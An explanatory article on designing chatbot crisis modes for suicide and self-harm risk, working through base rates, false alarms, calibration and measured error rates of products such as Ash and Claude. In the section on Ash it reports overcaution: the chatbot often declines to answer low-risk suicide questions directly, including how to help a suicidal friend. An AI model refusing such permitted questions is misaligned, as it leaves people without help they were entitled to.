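# When a language model should enter and leave a crisis mode

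## What a crisis mode is and how rare real crises are

A crisis mode is a different way of responding that a model or product adopts when it judges that someone may be at serious risk. Companies that run chatbots use such modes when a conversation suggests suicide, self-harm, psychosis or violence. The chatbot may give the number of a crisis line, withhold some information, hand the conversation to another model or bring in a person. The subject drew wide attention in 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT*, they claim that the chatbot gave their son specific advice on how to kill himself. OpenAI has since added parental controls and widened access to crisis hotlines.

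Deciding when to enter or leave such a mode is hard because people in crisis write a tiny share of all messages, and many of them use the same words others use to describe a bad week at work. Researchers have the most data on suicide risk, so most of the numbers below concern it.

### An ambiguous remark

Suppose someone asks a chatbot late on a Sunday to tidy up a resignation letter. After two rounds of edits, the person writes that the job has taken up their whole year, that they just want it all to stop, and that the second paragraph is still too long. They finish the letter, and twenty minutes later they ask which sleeping tablets a pharmacy sells without a prescription.

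Most people who write such a sentence about a job probably mean the job, but a few mean their life. Carrying on with the second paragraph is a choice, as is asking what the person meant or offering a helpline. If the chatbot does enter crisis mode, it also has to choose how strongly to respond. One sentence of concern before the shorter paragraph is little trouble for a tired employee, while refusing to go on with the letter or messaging a relative could do considerable harm.

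The person then asks about tablets. On its own, this would be an ordinary question for a pharmacist, but twenty minutes after that remark, the person could be looking for a way to harm themselves. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) makes the general point that earlier signs of distress can change the meaning of an ordinary-looking request. Whether the chatbot treats the question differently depends on the crisis mode still being on. The designers need to have decided whether the mode would end if the person had added "the job, I mean, I'm fine". They also need to have decided whether anything from Sunday's conversation should affect the chatbot's answers on Thursday, when the same person comes back for help with a cover letter.

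These choices correspond to the parts of any crisis mode. The evidence is whatever the system can take into account, such as the latest message, the earlier ones and sometimes the user's age. The trigger is the signal or rule that switches the mode on, and the threshold is the probability of risk above which the system makes a given response. One product can have several thresholds, such as a low one for showing a helpline number and a much higher one for contacting a relative. The response is what changes for the user. Stored state is what the system keeps after the message that triggered the mode, and the exit is the rule that ends the mode. Designers can leave some of these parts implicit. For example, a model with no crisis flag still receives the earlier messages along with each new one, so the conversation serves as stored state, and the mode may have no exit except the end of the chat.

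A trigger that reads each message in isolation can fail badly. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of the researchers work. One user had described a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts and colours for the level of risk. Later messages used only the code, and Ash's safety classifier did not fire because none of them explicitly mentioned self-harm or suicide.

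### Where the parts sit

In the simplest kind of crisis mode, the model itself judges when to enter it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, shapes that judgement through training and through the system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before each conversation. A separate classifier, usually a small model that only scans conversations, can trigger the mode instead. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes a crisis banner that appears when a classifier triggers it.

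A router chooses which model answers. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes one that redirects the parts of a conversation that show signs of acute distress. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the router works message by message and that each switch is temporary. A note carried between chats can hold the stored state, as OpenAI's "safety summaries" do for a limited time. A human reviewer can check cases at the highest threshold. In OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), trained staff review a case before the company notifies a person the user has chosen.

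A product may use several of these at once, each with its own conditions for starting and stopping. The person with the resignation letter might then see a banner above a reply written as if the remark were a complaint about work, or see no banner but get overly cautious answers to every later question.

### False alarms and misses

A trigger can fail by firing when the risk is absent, which is a false alarm, or by not firing when the risk is present, which is a miss. Sensitivity is the share of real cases in which the trigger fires, and specificity is the share of harmless cases in which it doesn't. Neither depends directly on the base rate, which is the share of messages, conversations or users in which the risk is present.

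In the Ash study, blinded clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal or self-harm content in 6 of them, a base rate of 1.0%. Stamatis and colleagues used a language model as an automated judge, and it flagged those 6 conversations and 5 others. Its sensitivity was therefore 6 out of 6, and its specificity was 589 out of 594, or 99.2%. With only 6 real cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%, so a judge that misses nearly half of real cases could have produced the same result by luck. The interval for specificity is much narrower. Despite the high specificity, 5 of the 11 alarms were false, so the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real cases, was only about 55%.

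Lowering the threshold for crisis mode catches more people who are talking about ending their life, but also more who are only talking about their job. Raising it does the reverse. OpenAI writes that it has to tolerate some false positives in its own measurements to detect a useful share of rare conversations.

### Published base rates

The most widely used figures for a general chatbot come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). It gives two rates for each kind of concern, one per user active in a given week and one per message.

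| Possible signs of | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide risk | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI estimates that one message in 2,000 contains a sign of suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of suicide with or without any wish to act on them, and that one in 10,000 contains a possible sign of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Dawn estimated that each week about 1.2 million people showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and slightly fewer than 600,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap because one person can show more than one kind of sign.

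OpenAI calls these its best current estimates and warns that they "may change materially" as its definitions and methods develop. It adds that because the events are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the result considerably. The figures also count signs in text, so they miss people at risk who never mention it and may include novelists writing about a character at risk. Other researchers still use them because little other data exists. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) applies the 0.15% to US users of all the main chatbots, states its assumption that people behave similarly across them, and notes that Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini as of May 2026.

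### Messages, conversations and people

The user rates in the table exceed the message rates because a single message is enough to count a person for the whole week. For psychosis and mania, both columns appear to measure the same thing, so the two rates can be compared. If 0.07% of users send all of the 0.01% of messages, then each of them sends, on average, a number of such messages equal to one seventh of an average user's weekly total. For people who write as much as the average user, that is about one message in seven, though the published rates are rounded so heavily that anything from one in fifteen to one in four would fit. Even at the high end, most of their messages that week show no signs of psychosis or mania, so a trigger that evaluates one message at a time will usually be evaluating an ordinary one.

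The same inference doesn't work for the suicide row, where it would suggest that one message in three carries a sign. The user figure covers only explicit planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and ideation alone, so the two don't cover the same people.

The share of users also depends on the period measured. In a fixed group of people who use ChatGPT every week of the year, if the same 0.15% showed explicit signs each week, the yearly share would also be 0.15%, but if different people did each week, it would be 52 times as large, or 7.8%. OpenAI's figure is compatible with both. Counting conversations adds a further complication because, as the incident-monitoring framework points out, one user may have several matching conversations, and a conversation that runs past the end of a week may count more than once.

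Specificity changes with the unit too. Suppose a trigger doesn't fire on 99.9% of harmless messages, and a user with no suicidal thoughts sends 100 messages in a week. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm that week is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. In practice errors cluster, because someone writing a crime novel sets off the same trigger repeatedly, so fewer people get false alarms but those people get many. A company that reports one error per thousand messages may therefore be interrupting a much larger share of its users than 0.1%. The relevant rate is for the unit the product acts on, which is the message for a router that chooses a model for each reply and the person for a system that alerts a relative.

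The rate depends as much on the product as on the unit counted. Ash's rate of 1.0% of conversations is high partly because people come to Ash to talk about their mental health. It is also based on only six cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2%. The rate is lower on a general chatbot because people also use it for many other things. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025, and software development alone made up around 40% of the use. In about one conversation in 300, the user was classified as severely vulnerable, meaning that their ability to cope or make decisions was severely compromised, for instance by an acute crisis.

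### Distress, ideation, intent, attempt

One in 300 is more than twice OpenAI's 0.15%, though the first counts conversations and the second counts people over a week. The rates differ probably because severe vulnerability covers crises of every kind, while OpenAI's figure covers explicit suicidal planning or intent. Similar figures can also measure different things. Sharma and colleagues report "severe reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of conversations, close to OpenAI's 0.07% of users with possible psychosis or mania. But their category concerns what the chatbot did, such as confirming a delusional belief or inventing information, and many of the people affected may not be ill.

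*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the definition of a mental health discussion affects the count. The researchers ran one classifier over 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. They found that 0.21% met a narrow definition, which required an identifiable real person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 4.90%, or 23 times as many, met a broad one, which required only that mental health come up in passing.

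The broad figure of 4.90% may include many false alarms. Compared with human reviewers on a sample of 370 conversations, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. At that specificity, it would flag about 31,000 conversations in a corpus the size of the full one even if none had any mental health content. That is slightly more than the 30,394 conversations counted in the broad figure. Either the classifier did better on the full corpus than on the sample, or false alarms make up much of the broad count. The narrow definition would give a lower rate in any case, but the factor of 23 is uncertain. McBain and colleagues recommend that future studies report crisis conversations separately from clinical help-seeking and everyday emotional talk. They give no rate for crisis conversations, so their study cannot replace OpenAI's estimate of suicidal ideation.

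Even within suicide risk, the base rate can differ several times over depending on which outcome a system is meant to detect. In the US government's 2025 household survey (SAMHSA, 2026), 5.3% of adults, or 13.9 million people, reported serious thoughts of suicide in the past year. About 4.9 million had made a plan and 2.3 million had attempted suicide. The CDC, the US public health agency, counted 48,789 deaths by suicide at all ages that year. Among adolescents aged 12 to 17, 10.3% reported serious thoughts and 2.9% an attempt, so a product with many teenage users faces both a higher base rate and more attempts relative to serious thoughts.

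Whether an alarm is false therefore depends on what the designers set out to detect. When the person with the resignation letter writes that they want it all to stop, an alarm is correct if it is meant to detect distress, but probably false if it is meant to detect suicidal intent. Based on the survey's figures, even a perfect detector of serious suicidal thoughts would be wrong about roughly five of every six adults it flagged if its makers used it to predict attempts within the year.

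## What an alarm is worth when crises are rare

Suppose a general chatbot receives a million messages and 0.05% of them are real cases, which is OpenAI's estimate for signs of suicidal ideation or intent. That makes 500 real cases and 999,500 harmless messages. A trigger with a sensitivity of 90% catches 450 of the real cases and misses 50. If its specificity is 99%, it also raises false alarms on 1% of the harmless messages, or 9,995 of them. Only 450 of the 10,445 alarms are real, so the positive predictive value is about 4.3%, or one alarm in 23.

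The trigger makes few errors of either kind, but harmless messages outnumber real cases by 1,999 to one, and 1% of the large group is far more than 90% of the small one. Bayes' rule, the theorem that turns the probability of an alarm given a crisis into the probability of a crisis given an alarm, gives the same answer as a formula. With p as the base rate,

positive predictive value = (p × sensitivity) ÷ (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

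Real cases that set off the trigger make up 0.0005 × 0.9 = 0.00045 of all messages. Harmless messages that set it off make up 0.9995 × 0.01 = 0.009995. Real cases are therefore 4.3% of the messages that set off the trigger.

### Why specificity matters most

The table shows how the result changes with each error rate, again for a million messages at a base rate of 0.05%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Real cases caught | Real cases missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
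|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 450 | 50 | 9,995 | 4.3% |
| 100% | 99% | 500 | 0 | 9,995 | 4.8% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 450 | 50 | about 1,000 | 31% |
| 45% | 99.9% | 225 | 275 | about 1,000 | 18% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 450 | 50 | about 100 | 82% |

Raising a trigger's sensitivity from 90% to 100% barely improves its predictive value, because it catches only a ninth more cases. Lowering the false alarm rate can help much more. Cutting it from 1% to 0.1% raises the predictive value to 31%. Even if the trigger then missed more than half of real cases, its predictive value would be higher than that of a trigger that catches every case but has a 1% false alarm rate.

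Real filters show the same pattern. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested three crisis filters on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises. The filter from Verily, the health company where most of the researchers work, had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. OpenAI's general moderation model had a sensitivity of only 41.9% but a specificity of 99.9%. At a base rate of 0.5%, the OpenAI model would have the higher predictive value, with 68% of its alarms being real crises, against 38% for Verily's filter. But it missed 523 of the 900 crisis messages in the test, so predictive value alone is not a sound basis for choosing a filter.

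The 68% projection is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 95%, because the specificity behind it comes from a single false alarm among 900 harmless messages. The specificities that matter at low base rates take a lot of testing to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a trigger's specificity is at least 99.99%, a tester would have to run about 30,000 harmless messages through it without one false alarm.

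Overall accuracy, the share of all messages that a trigger gets right, hides the problem. At a base rate of 0.05%, a trigger that never fires is right on 99.95% of messages, while the trigger in the first row of the table is right on only 99.0%.

### The base-rate fallacy

Many people judge an alarm by the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the condition is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

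OpenAI makes the same comparison in a footnote on precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity). It writes that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI also estimates that one in 10,000 messages contains possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, about 0.9% of the alarms from a trigger with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be correct.

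Axelsson mainly discusses software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. He assumes a small installation that produces a million log records and suffers two break-ins a day. Each break-in leaves traces in ten records, so one record in 50,000 is evidence of an attack. If the software catches every such record and falsely flags one in 100,000 harmless ones, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it falsely flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Missing some of the evidence matters much less. At the lower false alarm rate, software that catches only 70% of the attack records still has 58% real alarms. Axelsson concludes that the false alarm rate limits what such a system can do. He assumed the number of break-ins rather than measuring it, but the conclusion would hold for any similarly rare event.

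### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule is easier to apply in odds. Before the trigger fires, the odds that a message is a real case, called the prior odds, are 500 to 999,500, or 1 to 1,999. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the risk is present than if it is absent. For an alarm, it equals the sensitivity divided by the false alarm rate, here 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 90 to 1,999. This is a probability of 90 ÷ 2,089, the same 4.3% as before.

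For half of the alarms to be real, the likelihood ratio would have to be 1,999. A trigger with 90% sensitivity reaches that ratio at a specificity of about 99.955%.

This trigger misses 10% of real cases and raises no alarm on 99% of harmless messages, so the absence of an alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 0.1. It lowers the probability of a real case from one in 2,000 to about one in 20,000. Most of that reassurance comes from the low base rate rather than from the trigger.

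Moving the threshold changes the likelihood ratio of an alarm, and Stamatis and colleagues give an example from Ash. They ran their automated judge four times on each conversation. In September 2025, they sent clinicians every conversation that the judge had flagged at least once and Ash's own safety classifier had not flagged. The clinicians found suicidal or self-harm content in 45 of those 276 conversations (16%). This rule produced more false flags than clinicians could keep reviewing, so for the December sample the researchers required flags in at least three of the four runs. Clinicians found such content in 35 of those 68 conversations (51%). The samples come from different months, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

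### How context changes the prior

If a system has information about the conversation before the trigger fires, it can take its prior odds from the base rate among similar conversations instead of from the average message. The next table keeps the likelihood ratio at 90 and changes only the prior. The first and last rows use invented rates because OpenAI doesn't break its rates down by topic or by what users have said before.

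| Situation | Base rate | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging code (assumed) | 0.005% | 0.4% |
| Average message to ChatGPT | 0.05% | 4.3% |
| Conversation with Ash | 1% | 48% |
| User who recently disclosed a suicide plan (assumed) | 5% | 83% |

The same alarm is probably false in the first row and probably correct in the last. For the person with the resignation letter, the topic suggests a low prior probability of a crisis. If the same person had told the chatbot about a suicide plan a few days earlier, "I just want it all to stop" would be much more likely to indicate a crisis.

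If the trigger already reads the earlier messages, the disclosure has contributed to the alarm, and a designer who also raises the prior for it would count the same evidence twice and overstate the risk. The likelihood ratio may also differ between settings. The error rates of Ash's judge give a likelihood ratio of about 119. If those rates stayed the same at a base rate of 0.05%, the judge's predictive value would fall from 55% to under 6%. But the error rates might well change, since many harmless conversations on a mental health app are about distress, and these are probably harder to tell from a crisis than requests for code.

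### Calibration and a changed base rate

Many classifiers give a probability as well as an alarm. The probability is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens, so that about one in ten messages scored at 10% is a real case. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, argue that clinicians should use such probabilities instead of sorting patients into high and low risk. Sorting treats everyone in a group alike and separates two people whose scores fall just either side of the line. The argument also applies to a chatbot with several thresholds, because a bare alarm is little help in distinguishing a 2% risk from a 60% risk.

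Developers often train classifiers on equal numbers of crisis and harmless examples, because a random sample of real messages would contain very few crises. The classifier's scores are then right for a chatbot where half of the messages are crises. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a well-known correction. It multiplies the probability of each class by that class's base rate in real use divided by its base rate in the training data, then rescales the results to add up to one.

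Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of crisis and harmless messages gives a message a 90% probability of being a crisis, and the real base rate is 0.05%. The crisis term is 0.9 × (0.0005 ÷ 0.5) = 0.0009, and the harmless term is 0.1 × (0.9995 ÷ 0.5) = 0.1999. The corrected probability is 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.1999), or about 0.45%. We can get the same result in one step with odds. Because the training odds were even, the classifier's 9 to 1 is the likelihood ratio of the message, and multiplying it by the prior odds of 1 to 1,999 gives 9 to 1,999. A raw score of 99% corrects to 4.7%, and a raw score must reach 99.95% to correct to 50%.

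The correction does not change how the messages rank, so a company that reviews the thousand highest-scoring messages each day would pick the same thousand with or without it. But if the company contacts a relative whenever the risk exceeds 50% and uses the raw score, it would contact relatives about people whose real risk is below 1%.

Balancing the data may not make the classifier better at telling cases apart. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, a standard statistical model, in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022). Balancing did not improve how well the model ranked cases above non-cases, and it made the model strongly overestimate the risk of the rarer outcome. This effect was worse for rarer outcomes. Researchers who build suicide prediction models often don't correct the problem by recalibrating. In *Prediction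 models for self-harm and suicide* (2025), Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues reviewed 167 models and found that developers had corrected for imbalance in 41 but recalibrated only one of those to the original base rate. Developers had checked calibration for only 15 of the 167.

### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that only the proportions of crisis and harmless messages have changed, and that each kind still looks as it did in training. It also assumes that the raw scores are calibrated on the training mix. If only 70% of the messages scored at 90% in that mix were real crises, the corrected figure would be wrong.

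Nelson and colleagues' results show that the first assumption can fail badly. On the Verily test set, where the harmless messages were about things like appointments, insurance and diet, the Verily filter's specificity was 99.2%. On a second set, drawn from an NVIDIA safety dataset's messages on suicide and self-harm, it was 85.9%. Sensitivity barely changed, but the likelihood ratio of an alarm fell from about 124 to about 7. At a base rate of 0.5%, the filter's projected predictive value dropped from 38% to 3.4%. The predictive value of OpenAI's model dropped from 68% to 4.2%, little better than the filter's. A correction for the base rate could not have predicted either drop, because the projection used the same base rate for both sets.

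The harmless messages in the second set were probably harder to classify because more of them mentioned suicide or self-harm. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* is useful here because it treats each class as a mixture of subclasses whose proportions can change. For a crisis trigger, the harmless class might contain recipes, crime fiction, song lyrics and complaints about work. A chatbot that becomes popular with novelists could then get many more false alarms, even if the rate of real crises stays the same and the classifier handles each kind of message as before.

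A company may also not know its real base rate. Saerens and colleagues describe a way to estimate it from unlabelled data. The procedure starts with the base rate from training, corrects all the scores, takes their average as the new base rate and repeats until the figure settles. In a test on artificial data with a true rate of 10%, it estimated 14.7% using a classifier trained on equal numbers of each class. The test included no rate below 10%, so it is weak evidence that the method works at 0.05%, where a few mistaken scores could outweigh the real cases.

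### What suicide prediction studies found

Medical researchers faced the same base-rate problem when they tried to predict suicide from health records. The effect of the base rate carries over to chatbots, but the error rates don't, because the medical models forecast what a patient will do over the following months, while a chatbot's trigger mostly looks for signs of risk in what someone has just written.

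Belsher and colleagues reviewed 17 cohort studies of 64 prediction models, covering more than 14 million people, in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019). Most models had an overall accuracy of at least 0.80, but for most of them, no more than 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so.

Simon and colleagues describe one of the best-known models in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (2018). The 5% of mental health visits with the highest scores accounted for 43% of later suicide attempts and 48% of suicide deaths, eight to ten times the group's share of visits. Even so, only 5.4% of the patients in that group attempted suicide within 90 days, and 0.26% died by suicide.

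*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a later review of newer methods, found much the same. It pooled 53 studies with 35 million records. Specificity was 91% to 95%, and sensitivity was about 45% in the cohort studies, so the algorithms classed more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide as low risk. The likelihood ratios were between 6.5 and 9.9. The reviewers calculated what a likelihood ratio of 10 would mean in different populations. For suicide in the general population, with a yearly rate of 0.01%, the predictive value would be 0.1%. Among people treated in hospital for self-harm, it would be 17% for suicide in the following year and 66% for another episode of self-harm.

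Study design can hide how much rarity lowers an alarm's predictive value. In a case-control study, researchers choose how many cases to include, and many include as many cases as controls. Spittal and colleagues list a study by Edgcomb (2023) of 600 children in emergency departments, 47% of whom were cases. Its likelihood ratio was 10.4 and its predictive value was 90%. For suicide deaths, the model from Simon and colleagues had a slightly higher likelihood ratio, 11.0, but a predictive value of 0.3%. The two studies predicted different outcomes, but the gap in predictive value comes almost entirely from the share of cases in each sample.

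Where the base rate is high, even weak evidence can give a useful predictive value. *Prediction of suicide attempts* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) studied psychiatric patients in an emergency department, 12.9% of whom attempted suicide within a month. In the quarter of patients that the best model ranked highest, 30.7% did, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 3. At a base rate of 0.05%, a chatbot trigger needs a likelihood ratio of 900 (90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity) to reach about the same predictive value.

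### Whether weak evidence is useless

Spittal and colleagues conclude that these algorithms are too inaccurate to be useful for screening patients or deciding who gets intensive treatment. They estimate that an algorithm could be clinically useful only with a likelihood ratio of at least 50 where the base rate is at least 6.5%, or at least 20 where the base rate is at least 16%. Both combinations imply a predictive value of nearly 80%. They doubt that real services could reach that value, partly because the most useful predictions cover the days or weeks after discharge, and the base rate over such a short period is even lower.

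Seyedsalehi and Fazel had answered similar criticism of earlier models in 2024, arguing that whether a predictive value is too low depends on what the alarm is for. They cite an economic evaluation of suicide prediction in US primary care. At a specificity of 95%, a programme of safety planning and telephone calls was worth its cost if at least 0.8% of the flagged patients would attempt suicide, or if at least 0.07% would die by it. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the thresholds were 1.7% and 0.2%. The predictive values of the model from Simon and colleagues exceed all four thresholds, but they come from specialist mental health visits, where the base rate is probably higher than in primary care.

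The two sides disagree by a factor of about a hundred on how good a prediction has to be, mostly because they have different responses in mind. Spittal and colleagues are concerned with scarce, intensive care such as psychiatric admission, which is a serious waste when given to the wrong people. A phone call to someone who turns out to be fine takes little effort. Seyedsalehi and Fazel have the better argument here, since a low predictive value only makes an alarm weak evidence, and people often act sensibly on weak evidence when acting takes little effort. In computer security, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* takes a similar position. It notes that acting on every alarm is costly but that ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and it proposes rules for responding to them.

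The chatbot's alarm raises the probability of a real case from one in 2,000 to one in 23 (4.3%), and the roughly 1% of messages it flags contain 90% of real cases. For the person with the resignation letter, that might justify asking what they meant. It would hardly justify messaging a relative, since 22 of every 23 relatives would be alarmed about someone who just has a bad job.

Spittal and colleagues' argument about misses is harder to answer. If a hospital offers help only to the patients an algorithm flags, most of those who later harm themselves will get none. They recommend assessing the needs of everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm and offering effective aftercare without first sorting patients by risk. A chatbot could do something similar by treating every ambiguous remark with some care, whether or not it sets off the alarm, and reserving the alarm for responses that would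 be excessive if given to everyone.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel write that a low predictive value may not be a problem if being flagged does the person no harm. They knew of no trial that had tested how clinicians' use of a suicide prediction model affects patients.

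## Measured errors of models and classifiers

The trigger with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity was hypothetical. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured the errors of real triggers and graded models' responses to people who seemed to be in crisis. Most used curated test sets, in which clinicians or language models write the conversations and a large share involve crises. The high share of crises makes these sets useful for finding missed cases, but estimating how often a system would interrupt ordinary users requires real traffic.

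### Real conversations with Ash

The most detailed figures from real traffic come from the audit of Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI trained to recognise risk and offer crisis resources. A separate classifier, which cannot see Ash's replies, also shows a banner when it detects a risk of suicide or self-harm.

Stamatis and colleagues sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had consented. Their automated judge flagged 800 conversations, and Ash's classifier had flagged 456 of those. The other 344 make up the two samples described in the last section. Clinicians found suicidal or self-harm content in 80 of them, and in 77 of those 80 the chatbot had offered crisis resources even though the classifier had missed the risk.

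That left three conversations, or 0.015% of the sample, without any resources. All three concerned self-harm rather than suicide. In one, the only sign of this was the letters "SH" in the user's last message. In another, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no number. In the third, it talked the user through an urge to self-harm, and the user later thanked it in a comment because the urge had passed.

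The researchers call their failure rate a lower bound because clinicians read only conversations that the judge had flagged. In the random sample of 600 conversations described earlier, the judge left 589 unflagged, and clinicians found no suicidal or self-harm content in any of them. But a sample of that size can't rule out such content in 0.5% of unflagged conversations, which would be nearly 100 of the 19,200 that the judge left unflagged in the audit. If those conversations exist, nobody has checked whether Ash offered help in them.

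The classifier did much worse than the system as a whole. Even if all 456 conversations flagged by both the classifier and the judge were real cases, the classifier missed 80 of 536, or 15%. If only half were real, it missed 26%. Clinicians did not read the conversations the classifier flagged, so the audit can't show which figure is closer, and it gives no false alarm rate for the banner.

One of the curated tests in the same paper suggests that Ash can be too cautious. The researchers gave Ash and three OpenAI models 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had sorted by risk. Ash directly answered the lowest-risk questions, such as which US state has the highest suicide rate, only 5% of the time, while the OpenAI models answered them every time. On the next group, which included how to help a friend who may be suicidal, Ash gave direct answers 27% of the time and the OpenAI models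 about 90%.

Stamatis and colleagues present Ash's reluctance to answer directly as a strength. It probably is one for high-risk questions, which Ash never answered directly and GPT-5.1 answered directly 79% of the time. But if someone who wants to help a friend doesn't get a direct answer, that is very like a false alarm, although asking a question back would be milder than refusing.

### Anthropic's banner and Claude's replies

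The classifier behind Anthropic's crisis banner looks for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. The banner then points the user to helplines in their country. The classifier is therefore working as intended when a novelist's chapter triggers it, though the same result would be a false positive in a system meant to detect real intent. Anthropic gives no error rates for the classifier. The figures it published in late 2025 concern the model's replies and come from tests run without Claude's usual system prompt.

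| Model | Appropriate replies to single messages with clear risk | Refusals of harmless single messages | Appropriate behaviour in longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 0.075% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 0.075% | 78% |

All three models look nearly perfect on single messages, but Opus 4.1 fell short in 44% of scenarios with longer conversations. The longer test is also more demanding, because a model has to ask clarifying questions where needed and offer resources without being overbearing.

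The refusal rates are very low, but they don't measure how often a model enters a crisis mode by mistake. If a model answers a question about suicide prevention research and then adds an unwanted helpline number, that is a false alarm, but it doesn't count as a refusal.

Later scores are hard to compare with these because the grading changed. *Section 8*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 94% on longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, against 64% for Opus 4.6. The summary attributes the gain to updated graders that check for crisis referrals and for how the model treats its role as an AI, so some of the improvement may come from the change in grading. That change may also explain why Opus 4.6 appears so much worse than the older Opus 4.5.

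Newer models don't always do better. In June 2026, Anthropic reported some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm. It said changes to its chat app's system prompt had largely fixed them. Other companies' products built on the same models don't automatically get that prompt, so their users may still have encountered these regressions. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described mixed results compared with Mythos 5 across its safety evaluations, which include user wellbeing.

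### Detection deep in a conversation

Anthropic's longer conversations differ from its single messages in difficulty as well as length. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, separated the two by testing the same statements at different depths in a conversation. They inserted 400 statements, some with suicidal ideation and some without, after 0 to 200 speaker turns of a transcript. Five transcripts came from psychotherapy and three were synthetic. Then 49 language models and 8 clinicians judged whether each statement contained suicidal ideation. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which limits how freely they could pick favourable analyses afterwards.

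Their measure was the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × predictive value ÷ (sensitivity + predictive value)

A perfect detector scores 1. In every model family, scores fell as the number of turns increased. Larger and newer models started higher but also declined. The clinicians averaged 0.86 at both 0 and 200 turns, but eight of the nine proprietary models still outscored them at 200 turns, so the decline does not mean that a human reader would do better.

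The researchers extended the test to 1,500 turns for twelve of the best models. Scores depended on the conversation's content as well as its length, and fell most when the earlier turns were adversarial. In the therapy transcripts, repeating the instructions recovered a median of 89% of the loss. The designer of a classifier that reads whole conversations can easily do this by putting the instructions both before and after the transcript.

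F1 does not show whether the models missed more real cases or raised more false alarms as the conversations got longer, and a crisis mode would need different fixes for these two problems.

### Late alarms and excessive replies

A trigger can also recognise a crisis too late. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, measured this for a safety layer made by Sword Health, the company where most of them work. The layer reads each message along with the earlier ones, and when it confirms a risk, it gives the chatbot a protocol for its reply.

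In one study, a language model played 200 patients, based on real posts about mental health, in conversations with two chatbot models, OpenAI's GPT-5-chat and the open-source Qwen3.5-27B. Five psychologists marked the places in the 662 transcripts where they saw a risk of self-harm or harm to others.

The layer had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 85% for whole conversations. For individual messages, its specificity was 96% but its sensitivity was only 57%, partly because it often fired later than the psychologists would have. Across the 264 risky conversations used for this comparison, it first fired on the same message as the psychologists in 55%, one message later in 14% and at least two messages later in 21%. It fired early in 2% and never fired in 8%.

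Late alarms count as successes in the 92% figure. If the person with the resignation letter really was thinking of suicide, an alarm two messages after their question about tablets would count as a success, even though the chatbot would already have answered it.

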